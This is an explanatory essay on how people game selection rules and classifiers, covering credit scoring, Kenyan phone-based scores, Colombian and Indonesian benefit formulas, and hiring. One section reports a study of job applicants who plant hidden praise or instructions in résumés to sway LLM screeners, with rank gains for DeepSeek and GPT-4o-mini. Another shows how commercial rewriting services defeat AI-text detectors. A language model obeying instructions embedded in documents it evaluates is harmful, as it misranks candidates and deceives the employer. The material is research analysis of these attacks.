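Lv and colleagues tested what happens when an institution prepares for perfectly rational gaming but people respond with human biases. They trained logistic regressions on six data sets, including the records of 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. The simulated people weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, overrated small chances of success, and had only a rough idea of how close they were to acceptance.

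These are the accuracy figures for the credit data:

| | Everyone responds rationally | Everyone has biases | One in five is rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for rational gaming | 76.1% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Classifier trained for biased gaming | 77.0% | 82.4% | 79.1% |

The classifier trained for rational gaming lost 6.6 percentage points when used on people with biases. On the other five data sets, the loss ranged from 5.5 to 8.4 points.

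The classifier trained for biased gaming did much better, but the test favoured it because the simulated people followed the same psychological theory used to train it, with slightly different settings. When everyone responds rationally, its lead of 77.0% to 76.1% is within the variation between test runs.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which errors increased. In a separate test, Lv and colleagues measured wrongful rejections from over-defence and wrongful acceptances from under-defence. They compared versions of their classifier that allowed for different biases:

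| Biases the classifier allows for | Accuracy | Over-defence error | Under-defence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 78.9% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| All but loss aversion | 77.7% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| All but overrated small chances | 77.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| All but rough self-assessment | 77.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Only one of the three | 73.5% to 75.9% | 7.1% to 9.3% | 7.1% to 9.2% |

Allowing for more biases reduced both kinds of error. The paper's explanation is less convincing, because it credits rough self-assessment with correcting over-defence, yet over-defence rose most when the classifier ignored people's tendency to overrate their chances.

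The comparison omits the classifier trained for rational gaming, so readers can't tell whether the fall from 76.1% to 69.5% came from rejecting more qualified people, accepting more unqualified ones, or both. It also omits an ordinary classifier trained as if nobody games, so it isn't clear whether preparing for rational gaming was worse than not preparing at all. The table doesn't name its data set, though according to the paper's appendix, tests of this kind used the credit data and a synthetic set of mobile payments.

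### Résumés that try to sway a language model

Many employers now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to sort job applications. Some applicants game these systems by adding text meant for the model, sometimes where a human reader won't see it.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such text changes a ranking. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini rank ten invented résumés against a real advertisement for an IT support job. They then added text to one or more résumés, either praise for the candidate or instructions to the model on how to decide.

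In some tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, five stronger candidates had ten years and five weaker ones had five. When just one candidate used the text, these were the average numbers of places gained:

| Who used the text | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
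| A stronger candidate | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among ten equal candidates, the average place is 5.5, so someone who always moved to first would gain 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, the average gain from either text was almost 4.5 places.

Baxi and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek imply a more serious problem than the one they describe, that weaker candidates could "occasionally" overtake stronger ones. A weaker candidate has only four equals to pass, so an average gain of 6.5 places means passing at least 2.5 stronger candidates on average. Praise worked less reliably, helping weaker candidates in only 41% of trials. But because the average gain across all trials was 3.0 places, praise must have moved them up at least seven places on average when it worked, past three or more stronger candidates. Praise mostly had no effect on GPT-4o-mini,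 but instructions helped weaker candidates in 46% of trials.

The gains shrank as more candidates used the text. With DeepSeek and ten equal candidates, they fell steadily, and hardly anyone benefited once about eight of the ten used it. The gains from instructions declined in the same way with GPT-4o-mini. When only weaker candidates used instructions, their gains were large at first but also shrank as more of them did so.

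Part of this decline is arithmetic. If *k* of ten equal candidates use a text that always puts them ahead of the rest, their average gain is

(10 − *k*)/2 places.

That is 4.5 places for one user, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and none for ten. Candidates who don't use the text lose the places that users gain. With five users, the other five would each lose 2.5 places on average, and with eight users, the other two would each lose 4. So if the text kept working perfectly, a candidate who refused to use it would lose more places as its use spread, even though each user would gain fewer. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure the other candidates' losses.

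The study also did not measure hiring errors. Every candidate met the advertised minimum of five years' experience, so none was unqualified by the employer's standard. Errors would arise only if places were limited. If the employer wanted to interview the five most experienced candidates, each less experienced candidate who reached the top five would be a false positive, and the more experienced candidate they displaced would be a false negative. A recruiter who read the shortlist might catch some of these errors. The study also covers only one job, judges quality by experience alone and uses only two models. Other models may respond quite differently.

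### AI-text detectors and rewritten text

An AI-text detector flags writing as the work of a language model. People who want to avoid a flag can have the text rewritten, and some companies sell software to do this.

The share of cases a detector misses means little without its false positive rate, because a detector that flagged everything would miss nothing. Three tests from 2026 report both:

| Test | Detector | False positive rate | Missed before rewriting | Missed after rewriting |
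|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 0% | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Jev | 5% | 27.2% | 43.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Binoculars | 5% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | 1% | 26% | 32% |

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 academic paper abstracts, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models existed. Neither of the two commercial detectors flagged any of those 306. The researchers then had a language model produce three new versions of each abstract, two by editing the original and one by writing a new abstract from the article. Finally, they ran these versions through a commercial rewriting service.

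Before the final rewriting step, many of the missed cases were edited versions. Pangram missed 2.6% of the abstracts that the model had written from the article. After rewriting, it missed 98.5% of all versions, so it must have missed at least 95% of the abstracts written from the article. Pangram had flagged no honest author in this sample, but it was almost useless against anyone who used the rewriting service.

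Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested five detectors on 92 passages by American federal agencies, AI versions of those passages, and 368 rewrites of the AI versions. They set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 5% of the human originals. Four of the detectors caught only 4% to 8% of the AI versions, little better than flagging texts at random, and 5% to 20% of the rewrites. Their low catch rates on the rewrites therefore don't show successful evasion, since rewriting made the texts slightly easier for them to catch. Only Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, caught many of the AI versions, and its catch rate fell from 73% to 57% after rewriting.

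The AI versions may have been unusually hard to detect, because the model had reworded human writing. Wang and colleagues cite another benchmark in which, at a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars and a similar detector caught 91% to 94% of text that AI had written directly, but only 15% to 31% of human text that AI had rewritten.

Evading detection can also harm the writer. Wang and colleagues checked 11 commercial rewriting tools on texts that contained numbers, names or quoted phrases. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the texts, though many of the changes were to quoted phrases and didn't make the text false. A student who hands in rewritten work therefore risks including wrong facts. Tests that measure only detection miss this risk, though standard models of gaming could include it.

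Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine AI-text detectors, each with a cut-off that flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts. All nine caught fewer AI texts after ordinary paraphrasing. The detection rate of one, Binoculars, fell from 74% to 68%. Another kind of rewording, which kept more of the meaning, reduced it to 30%.

Yet paraphrasing raised the AUROC, a common summary of performance, for five of the nine detectors. The AUROC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one. For Binoculars it rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Paraphrasing raised the scores of some AI texts that had looked very human, but it moved others from above the cut-off to below it. Anyone who looked only at the AUROC would have concluded that paraphrasing made evasion harder. Overall accuracy can hide a change in the mix of errors in a similar way.

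Results also vary greatly with the rewriting method. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), GPTZero caught 52% of rewritten text from the model DeepSeek, and two other detectors caught 58% and 71%. In the test by Karr and colleagues, GPTZero caught about 4%. The two tests used different texts, different rewriting tools and probably different versions of GPTZero, and the 2025 test didn't hold the false positive rate fixed, so neither figure measures how well GPTZero works in general.

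### Flags on honest writing

A false positive rate of 0% on old abstracts doesn't guarantee the same rate on new ones. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Some of those authors had probably used AI, so these figures aren't false positive rates. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts but only 2% of chemistry abstracts, and in the wider sample, texts with more long and academic words tended to get higher scores. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or Pangram may misclassify their style as AI-written, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

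When a language model edited the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 without seeing the rest of the article, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. Fewer than one in twenty texts that had gone through the rewriting service were flagged. Karr and colleagues therefore conclude that authors who use AI only to polish their own work now run a greater risk of punishment than those who deliberately evade detection.

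A flag on an AI-edited abstract is a false positive if the university allows AI editing and a true positive if it doesn't. Karr and colleagues count these abstracts as AI writing when they calculate missed cases and as human writing when they calculate the risk to honest authors. They also asked the model to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar, so the edits may go further than some universities allow.

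Human writing can also change in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Shill and Nandi altered human texts in the same ways as AI texts, which most earlier tests had not done. Some alterations changed the underlying characters in ways a reader wouldn't notice. One of these led Binoculars to flag 62% of human texts and a simpler detector to flag 98%, at cut-offs that had flagged about 1% of clean human texts. One version of Fast-DetectGPT separated clean texts more accurately than another, but it flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts, while the less accurate version flagged 2%.

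Institutions can prevent most of these false accusations by cleaning the text before they test it. Cleaning lowered the simpler detector's false positive rate from 98% back to 1%. There is no similar fix for short texts. RADAR, another of the nine detectors, flagged 61% of human texts that the researchers had cut to 50 words, though Binoculars stayed reliable at that length. Shill and Nandi also cite a 2023 finding that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test.

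A writer who fears a false accusation might change honest work to look less like AI. None of these tests observed people doing that, but one result suggests it could work. The rewording that cut the share of AI texts Binoculars caught to 30% also made human texts look more human. For detectors that rely on how predictable each word is, it reduced the false positive rate from about 1% to 0.3% or less. Honest writers could therefore protect themselves with the same kind of change that helps cheats, as innocent taxpayers could by lowering their risk scores. But they would have to spend time making their writing less natural, and the detector would get no better at telling honest writers from cheats.

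### How many people would respond

Suppose that a detector misses a share *m*₀ of AI texts as they stand and a share *m*₁ of rewritten ones, and that a share *q* of the people who submit AI texts have them rewritten. The detector then misses

(1 − *q*) × *m*₀ + *q* × *m*₁

of all AI texts. A simulation can estimate *m*₀ and *m*₁, but it can't estimate *q*. With Pangram's figures of 19.4% and 98.5%, the detector would miss 23% of AI texts if one person in twenty used the rewriting service, and 59% if half did. The same experiment is consistent with a minor nuisance and with a detector that fails most of the time.

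The formula also assumes that the people who rewrite are typical, but they may be the ones whose texts the detector was most likely to catch. It treats *q* as fixed, although harsher penalties could lead more people to rewrite or deter some from using AI at all. In the résumé rankings, even the effect of one applicant's added line depends on how many others add one, so an employer could not predict it without knowing how common the practice is.

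## Experiments with people

Experiments can observe how people respond to a rule, which simulations have to assume. Researchers show people a rule or a goal, give them a reason to score well, and record what they do. Counting false positives and false negatives also requires a yes-or-no decision about each person and a separate measure of who is qualified. None of the experimental results below includes both error rates, so they are better evidence of how people respond than of which errors result.

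### Misjudging a rule in plain sight

The standard model assumes that people who know a rule respond to it perfectly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this on 100 Americans recruited online. Each participant had to advise a family member who was applying to college and had ten hours to prepare. An AI system would predict whether the college would admit the applicant, and a bar chart accurately showed how much weight the system gave each part of the application.

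Some participants saw two features, a résumé and a cover letter. Others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The weights were either similar or very unequal. The first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and any further hours by 1 point each. Participants could therefore work out the best way to divide the time, but many didn't:

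| Weights | Features | Best answer | All ten hours on one feature | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2 | 21 people | 0 | 6 |
| Similar | 4 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Unequal | 2 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Unequal | 4 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With two unequal features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter, but participants on average spent about two hours too few on the résumé. With four unequal features, they spent about four hours too few on the interview, which mattered most. Eighteen of the 24 people in that group spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although the best plan was to spend none there.

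Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of this to people underrating the most important feature and overrating the least important one. They acknowledge that some people may not have wanted to neglect any part of the application. Some also spent too long on the résumé when the weights were similar, apparently because it had the lowest starting score.

People can divide their hours very differently from the best plan and still score almost as well. Suppose the résumé has a weight of three quarters and the letter one quarter. The résumé starts at 40 and the letter at 60, as in the experiment, so the overall score is 45. The best plan raises the overall score to 70, while spending six hours on the résumé and four on the letter raises it to 68.75. The difference changes the decision only if the cut-off lies between 68.75 and 70.

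The study measured only behaviour. The task had no cut-off, and nobody in it was qualified or unqualified. Each group had about 25 people, and the paper reports no bonus for a good answer. Real applicants have more reason to think carefully, but they rarely get such a clear explanation of the rule.

### Overshooting, falling short and not trying

To work out what misjudged weights would do under a cut-off, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a model. Suppose the true weights are again three quarters and one quarter, the cut-off is 70, and everyone believes the two features count equally. Four applicants might then respond like this:

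| Résumé | Letter | True score | Believed score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 65 | 70 | Does nothing and misses the cut-off |
| 50 | 80 | 57.5 | 65 | Adds 5 points to each feature and reaches only 62.5 |
| 70 | 50 | 65 | 60 | Adds 10 points to each and reaches 75, or gives up if that is too much effort |
| 72 | 64 | 70 | 68 | Adds 2 points to each, though 70 was already enough |

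The first two applicants have strong letters, so they think they are closer to acceptance than they are, and do too little. The other two have stronger résumés, so they think they are further from it than they are, and either do too much or don't try.

If the cut-off stays fixed, misjudging how to game a classifier can't get anyone in who couldn't have got in by responding perfectly. Clumsy gaming therefore produces fewer false positives than skilled gaming, which an institution might expect to benefit from, but it also produces more false negatives.

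Whether the institution gains depends on who falls short. Let *Q* be the number of qualified people, and *N* the number of unqualified people, who would get in by gaming skilfully but who miss because they misjudge the rule. Let *u*₊ be what the institution gains from accepting a qualified person and *u*₋ what it loses by accepting an unqualified one. Clumsy gaming leaves the institution worse off than skilled gaming if

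*u*₊ × *Q* > *u*₋ × *N*.

(The paper's proposition, as printed, has this condition the wrong way round, but its proof and discussion agree with the version here.)

Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate this with 20,000 simulated people who have two features. Qualified and unqualified people both average 20 on the first feature, but qualified people average 40 on the second and unqualified people average 30. The institution sets its rule as if nobody would game. When people game skilfully, more qualified than unqualified people reach the cut-off. When they misjudge the weights, many of those qualified people fall short, and enough unqualified people still pass that the institution does worse than before.

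For example, suppose skilled gaming would get 100 qualified and 60 unqualified people past the cut-off, but misjudgement makes 50 of the qualified and 10 of the unqualified fall short. The institution then has 50 more false negatives and 10 fewer false positives than if everyone had gamed skilfully. The other 50 unqualified people get in either way, so the extra harm comes entirely from losing qualified people.

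In a second version of the simulation, the qualified people average 30 and 50, and everything else stays the same. The institution now does better with clumsy gamers than with skilled ones. The same misjudgement can therefore help or harm an institution, depending on the people it judges.

A third version uses a different population and an institution that knows how people misjudge the weights and chooses the best rule given those mistakes. The institution still does worse than it would with skilled gamers. But qualified people are better off on average, because the adjusted rule accepts some who would otherwise have had to game or wouldn't have tried. This fits Jagadeesan and colleagues' finding that allowing for imperfect responses can lower the burden on qualified people.

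The model assumes that qualified and unqualified people misjudge the weights in the same way. If qualified people understood the rule better, perhaps because they knew the field, fewer of them would fall short. The user study can't test this because it didn't divide people into qualified and unqualified.

### What it costs to game a phone-based score

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in Kenya that paid people according to how they used their phones. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, such as how many calls and texts they made, without identifying them. The paper is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

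The app imitated those that lenders in Kenya use to score borrowers. People already game these lenders' rules. According to one news report the researchers cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them, such as whether they had a high income. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so changing phone use to earn a higher payment was gaming.

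The first stage measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks a participant had no reason to change anything. In others the app offered a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for each incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by *d* actions a week costs a person

½ × *c* × *d*² cents,

where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. This cost includes effort and inconvenience as well as money. If the reward is *b* cents per action, the best response is to change the behaviour by *b*/*c* actions. The estimates of *c* imply the following for someone without advanced technical skills:

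| Behaviour | *c* | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each | Cost of ten extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | 1.8 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | 1.9 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 | 56 cents |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

The pattern is plausible, but some of the figures are uncertain. In a simpler analysis, a reward of 1 cent per text led people to send an estimated 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.

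People also differed in how easily they could game the classifier. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who called their technical skills advanced found it 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from something else. The behaviours that were easiest to change on average were also those where people differed most, which supports Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on such features.

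### An ordinary rule and a gaming-aware one

In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as having a certain characteristic. The researchers compared ordinary rules, trained on data from weeks when nobody had a reason to game, with gaming-aware rules, trained to predict well after people had responded as the cost estimates implied.

For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents for each call a person made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text they sent, and added 0.07 cents for each text they received. The gaming-aware rule reduced the payment for calls only slightly, to 0.54 cents, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents and dropped the payment for texts received. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

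The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the rules and randomly chose whether to disclose it. Participants who weren't shown the rule knew only what the app was meant to predict. The others saw the formula and could use a calculator to see what they would earn by behaving differently.

For each rule, the researchers measured how far payments were from what people's actual characteristics would have earned them. The figures below are root mean squared errors, which give large mistakes extra weight, across all the characteristics tested:

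| | Ordinary rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed, model's prediction | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Rule disclosed, actual result | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the gaming-aware rule instead gave an error only 9% higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule. An early version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported about 8% instead of 9%.

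When nobody had a reason to game, the gaming-aware rule did only 8 cents worse than the ordinary rule. When the researchers disclosed the rule, the gaming-aware version did 51 cents better. The model had predicted an advantage of $3.76, mainly because it greatly overestimated the damage gaming would do to the ordinary rule.

Participants who didn't know the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Only 39% of the estimated changes were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when participants could see the rule. Most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance, but the difference suggests that participants who couldn't see the rule were trying to look like, say, high earners without knowing what high earners do.

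For income alone, the effect of gaming was small. People who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in weeks without a reward, though neither change was statistically clear. At the ordinary rule's rates, all the estimated changes together would have raised a payment by about 15 cents, compared with an average payment of $3.34. The gaming-aware rule's 19-cent advantage for income could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error would have existed without gaming.

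The overall advantage is statistically clear, but the choice of characteristics probably made it larger. One characteristic was how many texts a person had sent in their first week. A rule would naturally predict this from texting, the easiest behaviour to change. Björkegren and colleagues also say in an online appendix from August 2026 that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough. This criterion wasn't in their registered plan, and they acknowledge that it tends to select cases that are unusually sensitive to gaming.

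The experiment measured accuracy without distinguishing the two types of error. It had a separate measure of each person's characteristics, but the app paid graded amounts instead of accepting or rejecting people, and the error measure treated overpayment and underpayment alike. When the researchers disclosed the rules, payments averaged $3.96 under the ordinary rule and $3.54 under the gaming-aware one. The lower average may reflect less overpayment, but it doesn't show whether the gaming-aware rule also underpaid more people who deserved a high payment. A lender would need to know this before using such a rule to refuse loans.

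Few institutions could run an experiment like this before launching a rule, so Björkegren and colleagues also tried a cheaper method. They asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards, and then built rules from the guesses. For income, the predicted error under disclosure was $3.64 for the rule built from guesses, $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference. These figures come from the model of behaviour that overestimated the damage from gaming, so they show only that using rough guesses about costs may be better than ignoring costs.

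### Cover letters written with language models

Recruiters who read cover letters also apply a selection rule, though an unpublished one, and language models have made good letters much easier to write. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026) reports two field experiments on the effects. Language models improved applicants' letters, and weaker applicants' letters improved most. But the better letters didn't lead to more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that have less influence on recruiters.

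This result shows how a selection rule can withstand gaming without being redesigned. If recruiters already give little weight to the passages that a language model improves, those improvements won't get many unqualified people invited. Even so, the letters as a whole became less informative. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves. This should benefit strong applicants who write their own letters, as long as recruiters can recognise those letters.

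The number of errors may have changed even though the number of invitations did not, since unqualified applicants may have displaced qualified ones. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate from a model fitted to their data that the loss of information could make the matching of workers to jobs less efficient. Researchers need records of actual hiring, such as those from the job platform Freelancer.com, to see whether employers hire worse workers.

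### When writing help blurs or sharpens differences

Letters can remain just as informative when writing help becomes easy to get. Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia Business School, explains why in a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. The interview shares its title with a paper by Cowgill, Natalia Berg-Wright and Pablo Hernandez-Lagos, which combines a theoretical model with an experiment on how people screen job applicants and entrepreneurs.

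The theory builds on work from the 1970s by the economist Michael Spence. A signal such as a degree or a well-informed letter can separate strong candidates from weak ones if it is harder for weak ones to produce. When a tool makes the signal easier to produce, an employer can learn more or less from it, depending on who benefits most from the tool.

Let *a* be a candidate's ability without AI, *s* the quality of the letter they would write alone, and *g* the improvement they get from AI. The link between ability and the final letter is

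Cov(*a*, *s* + *g*) = Cov(*a*, *s*) + Cov(*a*, *g*),

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if two things tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If weak candidates gain most, the last term is negative and the letters tend to become more alike. If strong candidates gain most, it is positive and the differences tend to grow.

Suppose half the candidates are strong and half are weak. Without AI, strong candidates' letters score 70 on average and weak candidates' letters score 50. In each group, scores are spread evenly up to 15 points either side of the average. An employer who invites everyone at 60 or above then rejects 17% of the strong candidates and accepts 17% of the weak ones. AI could change this in two ways:

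| | Average letter, strong | Average letter, weak | False negative and false positive rates at 60 | Rates at a new cut-off halfway between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70 | 50 | 17% and 17% | 17% and 17% |
| AI helps weak candidates more | 75 | 70 | 0% and 83% | 42% and 42% |
| AI helps strong candidates more | 85 | 55 | 0% and 33% | 0% and 0% |

At the old cut-off, false positives rise and false negatives disappear whether strong or weak candidates gain more, because everyone's letter has improved. If strong candidates gain more, the employer can remove all the errors by raising the cut-off. If weak candidates gain more, raising it only replaces false positives with false negatives. An employer who saw more weak candidates getting through might conclude that letters had become useless, even when strong candidates had gained more.

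Cowgill thinks most people expect the blurring case, in which strong candidates' letters are already so good that AI can add little. Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that weaker applicants gained the most, which is consistent with this case. Cowgill's example of the opposite case is image generators, which may produce much better work for a trained artist who knows how to describe what they want. An employer choosing between artists might then learn more by asking them all to use AI.

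Fradkin objects that cover letters may show effort more than skill, since writing one for a particular job takes time. AI could then hide which candidates are really interested, even if it left their apparent skills unchanged. Cowgill's model also assumes that employers want to know what candidates can do without AI. If the job involves using AI, a candidate who benefits more from it may be better qualified, and the improvement in their letter partly reflects that.

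The design of a test can affect who gains most from AI. If many candidates can come close to full marks, AI mainly helps weaker candidates catch up. Cowgill suggests that tests on which fewer candidates come close to full marks could make it easier to find the best people. Fradkin gives the example of the take-home data analysis that some employers set. AI may help everyone produce a competent report, but someone who knows the subject can use it to produce a much better one.

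## Records of deployed systems

Records of deployed systems come from people with a real loan, benefit or job to gain, whereas researchers choose the stakes in an experiment. The records can also cover millions of cases. But an institution mostly learns the results of its own decisions, which reveal one kind of error much better than the other.

### Errors an institution can't see

A lender finds out whether the people it accepts repay. It never finds out whether the people it rejects would have repaid. The first lender in the earlier examples accepted 620 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of them were unqualified. Once those 60 default, the lender knows that its precision is about 90%. It doesn't know how many of the 380 people it rejected were qualified, and both of its error rates depend on that number:

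| Qualified people among the 380 rejected | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0% |
| 140 | 20% | 20% |
| 300 | 43% | 35% |
| 380 | 100% | 40% |

Every row fits the lender's records equally well.

Employers have the same problem. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study hiring on the online job platform Freelancer.com, where they can see how well a job went only for the worker who got it. They point out that this distorts comparisons even among the people hired. Someone hired despite a poor application probably had some other strength, so a poor application looks like a weaker sign of poor work than it is.

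Because of the gap in its records, a lender that learns only from them will also tend to overestimate the harm done by gaming and underestimate the harm done by its defence against it. When people gamed the first lender's fixed cut-off, false positives rose from 60 to 150 and false negatives fell from 140 to 70. The lender would notice the extra defaults but not that it was rejecting fewer qualified people. If it then raised the cut-off, it would see defaults fall but not the qualified people it had started to turn away.

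Records of a detection rule have the opposite bias. A tax office that investigates only the people it flags will learn which of them were innocent, if its investigations are accurate, but it won't learn about the guilty people it never flagged. Gaming therefore adds errors that the office can't see, though it can see when a stricter rule flags more innocent people. The office may believe its rule works well because nearly everyone it investigates turns out to be guilty, even if many other guilty people have learned to avoid a flag.

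Even a complete record of repayments wouldn't show directly who had gamed the classifier. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. Some of these savers may have moved money only to look reliable, which is gaming, while others may have built up savings that will help them repay, which is improvement. A lender that rewards saving will see the same account balance in both cases.

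### Colombia's poverty score

Benefit offices often know even less about their errors than lenders do, because they have no later event, like a default, to show whether a family was really poor. Researchers can still look for signs of gaming in the scores.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analyses the records of about 18 million people whom Colombian municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003 to decide who could get social benefits. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, education, and the family's members and income. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. In towns and cities, families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits.

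The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, the number of people with each score showed no clear break just above 47. From 1998, it dropped sharply there, and the drop grew over the following years.

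Camacho and Conover considered explanations other than manipulation. National household surveys, in which nobody could gain from a low score, showed no break at 47, which suggests that a change in the economy did not cause the break in the scores. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods also stayed about the same, which is evidence against officials having become better at finding poor families.

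The answers were also suspicious. The researchers looked for places and months in which unusually many families had nearly identical answers, and found about 415,000 people in such families. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about 50% of people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31 and had the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

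In most cases, the recorded score was the formula's correct result for the recorded answers. Cheaters had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score, so checking the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

The copied answers suggest that officials did much of the gaming, though some families also hid their possessions. Camacho and Conover link the officials' gaming to elections. Before the formula became known, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify them for benefits, and interviews peaked before the 1997 mayoral elections. Once people understood that they needed a low score, a politician could win more favour by providing one. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested. It seemed to be smaller where more people read newspapers or where there were many community organisations, which may have made cheating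 riskier.

The Colombian case is some of the clearest evidence of the pattern that the standard model predicts at a known cut-off. Like the New York teachers who adjusted exam marks, Colombian officials knew the cut-off and controlled the data. How far a family's score could shift depended less on the family's own efforts than on whether its local officials were willing to cheat.

The break is strong evidence of false positives, but it doesn't show how many there were, because some of the people with invented answers would have qualified anyway. If half of the 415,000 people would honestly have scored 47 or less, as in the 1993 survey, then cheating moved roughly 195,000 of them below the cut-off, or about 1% of everyone in the records. The true number could be lower if officials mostly invented answers for poor families. It could also be much higher, since the search would have missed any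 official who varied the invented answers. Björkegren and colleagues report that the later published version of the study put the manipulation at the equivalent of 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

The harm done by each false positive depended on how poor the family was. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 had an average income of about $49 a month per family member, after adjusting for local prices, which was not far above the $36 for people who scored 25 or less and far below the $682 for people who scored 75 or more. If an official lowered a family's score from 50 to 46, the money went to a family that didn't qualify but was still very poor, whereas if the score had started at 80, it went to a family that didn't need it.

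Camacho and Conover argue that the cheating took resources from the people who needed them most. That would follow if the budget was fixed, because each wrongly accepted family would leave less for the others. But the distribution of scores would not show that a family had lost out in this way.

The cheating also made the records less reliable as evidence. Researchers often measure a programme's effect by comparing people just on either side of its cut-off, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. After 1998, some of the Colombians just below the cut-off of 47 were there because officials had cheated. If they differed from people just above 47, for example in their political connections, the comparison would mix the effects of that difference with the effect of the benefit.

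### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Officials in Colombia knew the formula for scoring households. Most governments that use such formulas keep them secret, though anyone who answers the questions can guess what matters. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond in that situation in an experiment within Indonesia's benefit system, reported in *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*.

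Every few years, Indonesian officials interview the poorer part of the population to decide who can get benefits. The 2015 round covered 25 million households. Researchers arranged for the government to vary two of the questions at random among the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers asked households in some provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television, and households in the others how many rooms they had. The other question was either how many active SIM cards they owned or what kind of toilet they had. Before the interviews, officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would affect who got benefits.

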